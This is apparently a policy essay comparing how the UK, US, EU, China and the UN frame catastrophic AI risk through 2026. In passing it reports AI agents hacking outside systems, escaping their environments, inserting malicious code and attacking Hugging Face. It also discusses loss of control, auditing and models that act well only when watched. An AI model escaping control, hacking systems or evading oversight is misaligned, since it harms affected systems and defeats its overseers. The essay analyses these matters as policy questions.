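Although the security framing makes the institutes' names slightly misleading, it has also helped them survive changes of government. Kyle served a Labour government and Lutnick a Republican one, yet both kept a state body that tests whether AI can help with weapons and hacking. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety but kept the institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement that the American institute's core mission would continue, with support from both parties.

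Critics worry about harms that nobody intends, such as those from biased diagnostic tools. The focus on security may steer money away from these problems and towards fighting criminals and hostile states. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as "deeply concerned" about the British change.

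This criticism is only partly right about the British institute, whose publications show that it has kept studying social effects and has done more work than before on loss of control. Security methods also help with some kinds of loss of control. For example, a bank can restrict an AI agent whose goals it doesn't know with many of the same limits it uses to reduce what a dishonest employee could steal. These methods help much less when people surrender control gradually, and they don't address the complaint about bias.

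The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and argued that such systems have weaknesses that could threaten national security. Kyle's department described the partnership as a way to assess AI's risks. This does not rule out what AI Now feared, because a ministry that assesses a technology may also want to use it.

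The other main objection is that security work moves evidence out of public view. Kyle told his Munich audience that the institute would test models from any country and share the results with allies, but said "we can't discuss these results publicly". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help people do it. But secrecy also means that the public has to take warnings on trust and that outside scientists will find it hard to spot mistakes.

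In practice the institute has been more open than Kyle suggested. It named the models in the Zero Energy tests and published an account of its own failures in the summer of 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was less open, because AISI named no models or companies in its results and withheld the methods of its most sensitive tests. The report said that an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Naming the weaker model would have helped both customers choosing a model and anyone looking for one to misuse.

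## Opportunity and competition: catastrophic risk as secondary to growth and rivalry

Kyle renamed the British institute three days after the Paris summit, where Vance had told other governments to worry less about AI safety. Vance didn't deny that AI could do harm. He argued that nervous regulators might waste its benefits, and that authoritarian governments would use it to gain power over other countries.

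Governments that put growth or rivalry ahead of catastrophic risk use two different frames. The opportunity frame presents AI as a source of growth and better medicine that fear could keep people from having. In the competition frame, AI is a contest between countries, and the danger is coming second. Both frames treat caution as the source of the danger, so an official can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still consider that risk secondary. This view has some merit because delay can also do harm. If AI could have found a drug a year earlier, patients die during that year who could have been treated.

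The opportunity and competition frames conflict when a rival country succeeds. If a Chinese laboratory used AI to cure a cancer, an official who cared about opportunity should be delighted, because Americans could take the drug too, while one who cared about competition might be alarmed. Most officials use both frames at once, which makes the conflict harder to see.

Trump's executive orders tend to emphasise rivalry. In January 2025 he made it policy to sustain "America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and security, according to the Federal Register (2025). His November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, placed America "in a race for global technology dominance", according to the text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. In a December order, also in the Federal Register, he wrote that leadership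 in AI would promote security and "dominance across many domains". He had presented dominance as a means to human flourishing in January, but by December it was one of the goals. The change may be loose drafting, though it fits the way he talked about AI the following year.

### From Paris to Delhi

Bletchley hosted a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and New Delhi an "impact" summit. Vance opened his Paris speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain.

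His best argument was that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Rules often favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more customers. But a company can also profit from a true warning, so the possible benefit to the company is only a reason to check its evidence.

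About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the resulting voluntary commitments. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. They did not repeat the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm or take up the thresholds for severe risk that ministers promised at Seoul.

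Britain and the United States refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vance's speech suggests that it disliked the prospect of international regulation and probably would not have wanted more in the statement about danger. Someone who knew only that both countries had refused could easily have concluded that Britain had joined the American turn away from safety, and the renaming three days later would have seemed to confirm it.

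In New Delhi a year later, more than eighty countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the United States, endorsed the final declaration. They described secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for public trust and economic benefit, and recognised the industry's voluntary measures. They did not warn of catastrophe or loss of control, although Bengio's group had devoted a chapter to loss of control in its second scientific report, published a fortnight earlier.

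The companies' promises also changed. At Seoul they had promised to say when a model's risks would become unmanageable, while at Delhi they promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili would help many people, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

The United States signed the Delhi declaration without changing its position on international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could sign because the declaration required so little of it. The text also had no sentence about catastrophic harm like the one rival governments had agreed on at Bletchley, and far more governments signed it.

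### The AI Action Plan

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy, and its full title begins with "Winning the Race". It also deals directly with severe risks in two sections, using the language of national defence, which might surprise anyone who had heard Vance in Paris.

America's AI Action Plan says that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It asks CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. Because America leads in AI, the plan says, the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have.

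This is a clever way to make testing part of the race. It works well for misuse, because an army that knows what a model can do in hostile hands can prepare for it. It works less well for loss of control, because an American model that escapes its operators' control is a problem at home regardless of what it reveals about China's future models.

The other section covers control and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Officials admit that developers of frontier systems often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The officials consider this a problem because it makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They propose a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.

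Someone who feared loss of control would want much of the same research, but the motive affects how the results are used. A general who wants a dependable system can stop once it is reliable enough to use, while someone worried about loss of control would also ask whether to use it at all. The plan does not name any test result that should delay a model.

The harm of delay came up again when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. An earlier draft would have asked companies to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order shortened this to about a month. In the order's policy statement (Federal Register, 2026), Trump promised to harden information systems against "external threats" and protect American inventions from theft by adversaries.

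A month is probably enough time to test whether a model can break into a company's network, but it is a short time to test whether a model behaves well only when someone is watching. The British institute's hardest network test took about fifteen hours in the median run.

### A president as the guardrail

By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace. On September 12 Amodei published an essay that cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness and that the companies would need the government's help with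 international coordination.

Trump answered on social media on the 14th that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, also quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claiming that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres which pleased only China. In a separate post he attributed the worries about AI to America's lead and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

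In these posts, the harm is losing the lead or losing growth, the people who want limits are the cause, and Trump is the one who should act. He didn't say whether he thought a swarm of agents could do what Amodei feared.

The most serious part of his answer was that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. It had used some of that power. As Scribner notes, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. But prosecuting a company afterwards does little good if nobody can undo the damage, and one man's judgment is a guardrail only until he leaves office.

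According to the Associated Press, building AI infrastructure had accounted for a large share of American growth in Trump's second term, and shares slipped that Monday at the prospect of a slowdown. But ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao as arguing that productivity gains remained concentrated among data centre operators and software developers. If he is right, much of the growth so far has come from building AI, and the larger benefits that officials promise have yet to appear.

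On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry also criticised the calls to slow down, contrary to what Trump's posts would suggest. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Chinese government's public statements may differ from what it hopes will happen.

### The Joint Commitment

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also called an accord on super intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of checks:

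1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
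4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the work.

The clause on hacking is a change from June, when Trump wrote about external threats. Here he put his name to a promise about what the companies' own models might do. The word "unintended" is close to the British minister's wording earlier that month, that agents had acted beyond what their operators intended, and each leaves open whether a model disobeyed.

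The auditing promise is weaker than it looks because the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could confirm that the controls work without mentioning that they are far too limited for the risk.

No one announced a penalty for companies that broke the safety commitments they had reached with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told journalists that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models", which is hard to reconcile with the promise to let auditors do so. He treated the danger as misuse, listing the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who put AI to bad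 use.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the pact as industry self-regulation, though the text refers to possible future "laws or regulations". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, a report that weakened the case for asking the public to rely on self-policing.

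Those involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility thanks to the president's leadership. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

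Electoral pressure probably explains why Trump went from ridiculing guardrails to signing some within two weeks. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported a poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump called the accord "a form of protection".

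Jensen Huang of Nvidia explained how safety fits with treating AI as an opportunity when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, a company should make AI safe so that people will buy it. That is a decent reason for most precautions, but it doesn't cover dangers that customers can't see or that fall on people who aren't customers.

Anthropic used very different language with investors that week. Basu notes that the company warned in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal incentive to disclose serious risks to investors, but not to include them in a one-page accord.

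In early December the White House gave dates for the accord, saying that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

### How a warning became a compliment

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For most of its history, the idea of superintelligence was discussed mainly by people who worried about it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect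 that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He made the term famous with a 2014 book of that name about why such a machine might be disastrous. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely.

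AI companies had meanwhile begun to use the word "superintelligence" for what they hoped to sell. Investors were attracted by the same power that frightened Bostrom. Meta named a division after superintelligence in 2025, and Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence".

Trump then removed the threshold. He pitched the name at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc reports that Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", without offering the old name as an option. "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

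In the order, which Giella quotes, Trump argues that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". That is a defensible description of the best models of 2026. But he applies the name to everything the law already calls AI, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including spam filters.

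The order changes very little else. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it covers correspondence, websites, reports and other documents without statutory force, and does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) links that task to his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, where he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

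The new usage makes the danger harder to discuss. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence around the start of December, he meant machines that far surpass people. Under the definition in Trump's order, his ban would cover spam filters and satnavs. Nobody will misread Sanders that way, and the order doesn't alter existing statutes. But his critics can now easily mock the proposal, and officials who want to warn about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense have to explain first that they don't mean the ordinary kind.

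Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord's name simply meant AI. Harris had similarly stretched "existential" in 2023 to cover harm to one person's life.

Even people who welcomed Trump's new term, "Super Intelligence", have narrowed it again. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI programme in November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond reserves "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and keeps "artificial intelligence" as the broad term that includes chess engines. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, opposes the renaming but agrees with Hammond on most of what the term should mean. He would use it only for a frontier model at or near the "high bar" of super intelligence.

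Agencies complied quickly but unevenly. By the day after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, had retitled a 2017 web page *Super intelligence*. In early December Giella found that officials were mostly complying. However, the State Department's page on Pax Silica, which concerns the AI supply chain, introduced the initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 projects it listed included the term "AI", such as AXIS, short for AI-extended Interfacial Separations.

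Some of this is probably habit. But Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, openly refused to adopt the federal government's new term and ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Trump described people who still used the old term as "the enemy".

On 4 December he defended the new name again, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." He then briefly returned to what the word had meant for decades, adding that sometimes "it might be too super", so people had to be a little careful.

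### The competition argument

Trump's case against slowing down is more than a slogan. Stated in full, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If America slows the development of AI, it will lose its lead.
2. A rival's lead would be more dangerous than the risks of going fast.
3. So America should not slow down.

Whether slowing down would lose a country its lead depends on how long the lead is and on what slows. Trump says that America is ahead "by a lot", and a country that is far ahead can lose some time and still be ahead. Delaying a release is also different from delaying research. If a company is six months ahead and holds each finished model back for a month of tests while its researchers carry on, customers get every model a month late, but the company's research is still six months ahead.

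Defenders of the premise can reply that releases fund the next model, so delaying a release eventually slows development. Recursive self-improvement gives them a stronger reply. If AI speeds up the building of AI, a small lead could grow quickly, and losing a month early might matter much more than losing one later. This is plausible, but recursive self-improvement is also what alarmed Amodei and the directors of the British institute, so using it to defend the first premise makes the second harder to defend.

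*A rival's lead is more dangerous.* Part of this premise is easy to accept, since few people would want an authoritarian government to have by far the strongest AI. But officials who rely on it rarely compare the danger of a rival's lead with the danger of a catastrophe. Going fast is worth it only if it reduces the expected harm of a rival's lead (its probability times its severity) by more than it increases the expected harm of a catastrophe.

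Suppose, hypothetically, that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 40 to 20 percent and raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2 to 4 percent. Racing then makes sense if a Chinese lead would be more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Many people would say a Chinese lead meets that threshold if the catastrophe were a long failure of the banking system, but far fewer would say so if it were human extinction.

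The objection is strongest for loss of control, because it matters little which country's laboratory a system escapes from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were American.

One answer is that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it should be whoever is most careful. A country that is ahead can stop to fix a problem, while one that is level with its rival may not dare. Drexel and Withers of CNAS made a related point when they judged AI catastrophes especially likely to start in China. Amodei may have meant something similar when he said after the White House meeting that everyone needed to work together to win the race and "win safely". It's a good answer, but it supports using some of the lead for caution, which a country that follows Trump's conclusion never does.

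Chinese officials can make the same argument against slowing down as American officials, with the names of the countries swapped. If both governments accept it, both will go faster and face a higher risk, while the gap between them may stay about the same. Each might well prefer that both had slowed down. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. American law could change those dynamics among American companies, but changing them between countries would take an agreement.

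The usual objection to an agreement on AI is that a rival would cheat and nobody could prove it. The statements from Washington and Beijing on 14 September were not encouraging either. But twelve days later, according to ChinaTechNews, the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November. This falls far short of a limit on training, but it shows that the rivals can at least talk.

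Verifying an agreement is partly a technical problem, and governments can fund work on it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy that starts from uncertainty about the path to superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense. RAND advises the United States to keep its options open by investing in safety, building technology to verify possible agreements and drawing up emergency plans. A government could do all of this without slowing AI development now, and it would then be able to slow down later if it had to.

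## Systemic risk and controllable AI: the terms of the EU, China and the United Nations

An agreement between rival governments to slow AI down would need terms that each side understands the same way. EU legislators write about "systemic risk", Chinese officials want AI to be "controllable", and United Nations bodies discuss severe danger alongside unequal access to the technology. None of these corresponds exactly to "catastrophic risk".

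### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Economists use "systemic risk" for the chance that connected failures bring down a whole financial system. EU legislators gave the term another meaning in the AI Act. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote the definition, which sets three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
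- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on one another's work.

Taken literally, the condition about the market would cover a model that half of Europe used and that harmed nobody, because its reach alone would have a significant impact. No regulator is likely to apply it that way, but the wording reflects the EU's approach of regulating AI mostly as a product on a market. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" sets no minimum probability, so it could cover an accident that a careful engineer can foresee but that has only one chance in ten thousand of happening.

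Legislators gave examples of systemic risk in Recital 110, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. The examples include major accidents, disinformation, help with weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The largest event they describe is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Losing a city would be a catastrophe by most standards, but it would be far smaller than the extinction that von der Leyen raised in her 2023 address. The list is open-ended, so a lawyer could still argue that larger disasters count.

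The legislators needed a measurable way to decide which companies have duties, and chose computing power. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This is a crude measure of danger, since a small model can be good at one harmful thing, but officials can apply it before anything has gone wrong.

### Four named risks

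The Act leaves the details to the code of practice of July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and companies may choose whether to sign. Its chapter on safety and security matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that a signatory must always assess:

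1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
2. loss of control
3. cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
4. harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's policy analysis (2025) gives threats to critical sectors and democratic processes as examples. But a company short of time will probably start with the four risks it must assess.

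Academic lists of systemic risks are much longer. Uuk and colleagues screened 1,781 documents and drew 13 categories of systemic risk from 86 of them, without judging how plausible any of the risks were. Their categories for control, warfare and security correspond fairly well to the first three of the four named risks, and those for information and democracy overlap with the fourth, manipulation. Their categories for economic disruption, discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power have no counterpart among the four. They also found that systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source.

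That finding may explain the short list. A company can test whether its model helps someone design a pathogen, but no test of one model will show whether AI is ruining a labour market. The four named risks are the ones that can be traced to a particular product and its maker, as a legal duty requires. The drafters may also have thought them the most severe.

A signatory to the EU's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. The company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure that the model has led to within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories also accept in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that they will often need the best available safety measures "unless systemic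 risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler means.

The code requires a company that can't rule out a risk to spend more money on it. British officials wrote in 2023 that they couldn't rule out an existential threat, but their statement didn't require anyone to act.

Neither the Act nor the code gives a probability for any of the four risks. As CSET explains, each provider has to estimate how likely and how severe its own model's risks are, decide whether they are acceptable, and keep adding safeguards until they are. A reader of the Act and the code can learn what OpenAI owes the AI Office after a breach, but not how worried to be. A law doesn't need to include such estimates, just as a fire code doesn't need to estimate the chance that a particular house will burn down, but the public then has to get its sense of likelihood from somewhere else, usually a speech.

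### Von der Leyen in September 2026

According to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission could enforce the rules on new general-purpose models from August 2026 and on older ones from August 2027. Six weeks after the first date, von der Leyen warned in her State of the Union address that the dangers of models that improve themselves were growing, and that hackers with advanced models could operate "on a level we never thought possible", according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). She also mentioned AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and called for Europe to "pace the frontier".

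Von der Leyen's main argument was that the heads of the most advanced companies were themselves calling for a slowdown on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. In 2023 she had also relied on a warning signed by company heads. These executives know their models better than anyone in Brussels, but they also have commercial interests. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The code of practice gives the Commission another possible source of information, since signatories have to send the AI Office their own risk assessments.

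The European Commission's official summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), published that day, is far calmer. Its quotation on AI begins "I am an optimist", and the first initiative it lists is a meeting with the main laboratories about how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". A journalist relying on the summary would have reported a plan to support work that companies were already doing.

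It is also unclear how pacing relates to the law. Von der Leyen called the AI Act "a crucial piece" of the guardrails. ALLAI notes that signatories of the code must go through the risk steps before large training runs as well as releases, so the rules could delay a model, but they do not set a pace for research. Risto Uuk, who led the study of systemic risks, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening the EU's digital rules.

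### What *anquan* and "controllable" cover

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. According to a translator's note in CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, chose "security" for the standard's official English title, while CSET's translators mostly used "safety". TC260 chose "safety" for the official English title of its AI Safety Governance Framework, so someone who read only the two English titles might expect the documents to cover different subjects.

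The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security", as in protection from a burglar who picks a lock, and "safety", as in protection from a door that jams in a fire. This makes it hard to express in Chinese the distinction that Kyle made when he renamed the British AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, since both names could contain *anquan*. The term also covers political content, such as a chatbot's answer about Taiwan that the Chinese government considers wrong.

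"Controllable" is just as broad. The term already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping presented in October 2023. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk by a Chinese state institute, quotes the initiative's call to improve the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The initiative also calls on developers to keep AI under human control, which is what a Western reader would expect "controllable" to mean.

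Chinese officials also want to control what AI produces. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to its translators. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that developers must guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and must test their models on at least 2,000 questions that they update every month. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When China Media Project asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two of them gave only template statements about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures.

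Chinese policymakers are also concerned with control over the supply of technology, and have long used the phrase "independent and controllable" for equipment that foreign governments can't cut off. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists the "unilateral coercive measures" of certain countries as a safety risk, including export restrictions that interrupt the supply of chips. An American official would call those restrictions a security policy.

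### Loss of control in the two Chinese frameworks

Version 1.0 used "loss of control" for an ordinary fault. In a paragraph on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and finance, it listed the term with interruptions and declining performance as problems that improper use or an outside attack might cause. The list of risks ended with a warning that AI might in future acquire resources, replicate itself, "become self-aware", seek power and try to seize control from humans. TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility. The first remedy it offered for ethical risks, filtering training data and checking outputs, would do little to stop a system that was replicating itself.

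Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it added a class of wider social and environmental risks and five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". The passage on loss of control also changed. In the English version in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the passage states that AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which it could gather resources, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control.

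The Chinese sentence is more cautious than the English one. Its literal meaning is that such a leap is not excluded, which the English version translates as "may". Chinese standards writers in 2025 therefore took much the same position on the likelihood of such a leap as British officials did in 2023.

However, they gave the danger more prominence than before. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a new appendix puts human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI and requires that people keep "the final decision-making authority". The framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Tsinghua CISS, its drafters wanted to prevent uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". This worst case is much larger than the one in the EU's recital,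 which describes harm to a single city.

None of this is binding. Sheehan and Singer point out that China's binding rules on AI have been driven mainly by control of political content, and they expect that to continue. An earlier case supports their view. In 2024 TC260 issued requirements telling providers to be careful with models that could "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin (2024), *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). When officials began turning those requirements into a more authoritative national standard, their first draft did not mention long-term risks. However, TC260 started work on a formal standard for grading risks ten days after it released version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer think China tends to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does.

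Chinese leaders usually present safety as a condition for development. In early 2025, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, compared AI to a car on a motorway and said that a driver who doesn't trust the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. That April, an official account of a leadership meeting used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI for the first time. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January 2026 report on AI safety governance from the state institute CAICT, argued that the industry can grow sustainably only if it builds safety into its development. In September 2026 the foreign ministry took a more reassuring line and criticised "fear-mongering".

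Like Ding, von der Leyen argues in her summary that Europe will never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing its risks. The argument is popular because speakers who make it don't have to choose between safety and growth. It offers no guidance for cases where safety measures don't work and someone must decide whether to proceed anyway.

### The United Nations

The UN's wording had to be acceptable to nearly 200 governments, most of them in countries without a frontier AI company. In a resolution of March 2024, the General Assembly described safe, secure and trustworthy AI as, among other things, "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and oriented towards sustainable development (quoted in Wasil and Durgin). These adjectives are hard to object to, but none of them means that people can switch the system off.

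*Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body's September 2024 report, says more about danger, but its best-known finding is that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of the seven prominent international AI governance initiatives it examined. The body's earlier interim report also described "missed uses" of AI, where excessive caution keeps people from its benefits. A country with too few doctors, for example, may suffer more from going without a diagnostic tool than from using one that makes mistakes.

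The advisers decided against recommending an international AI agency for the time being, but wrote that states might need a stronger institution, able to monitor and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They didn't define how serious the risks would have to be. In the meantime, they proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries with skills and computing power.

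The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI without prescribing policy. The panel devoted its first brief, in September 2026, to loss of control, although the advisers had put more emphasis on access to AI. The summer's incidents had probably made the subject unavoidable, and the panel's scientists don't need 193 governments to agree on every sentence they publish.

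### The three compared

| | EU (AI Act and code of practice) | China (frameworks 1.0 and 2.0) | United Nations (advisory report and scientific panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Four named risks, plus others to health, safety, rights and society | Forbidden content, supply disruption, weapons, job losses, loss of control | Exclusion from AI and its governance; loss of control in the panel's first brief |
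| How large? | A significant impact on the EU market; up to a city or community in the recital | Five grades; at worst a threat to human survival | The advisers set no scale |
| Who or what causes it? | The capabilities and reach of the most advanced models | Technical flaws, criminals, foreign governments and AI itself | Gaps in governance and capacity; for loss of control, a misaligned goal, capability and opportunity together |
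| How likely is it? | No figure; each provider makes its own estimate | No figure; loss of control "not excluded" | No figure; the panel found that all three factors had already occurred together |
| On what evidence? | Providers' tests, which they report to the AI Office | Version 1.0 offers none for AI seizing control | Published research and, for the panel, the incidents of 2026 |
| Who should act? | The provider, with the AI Office as enforcer | Developers, service providers and users, under state guidance | Member states, working through the UN |

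The UN panel comes closest to usefully addressing likelihood, because it describes an event that has already happened and so is at least possible. The EU is clearest about who must act, and the Chinese frameworks are most explicit about how bad the worst case could be.

### Do China and the West mean the same thing by loss of control?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". If he is right, an agreement on loss of control should depend mostly on trust and verification, but otherwise two governments could sign the same text and understand it as committing them to different things.

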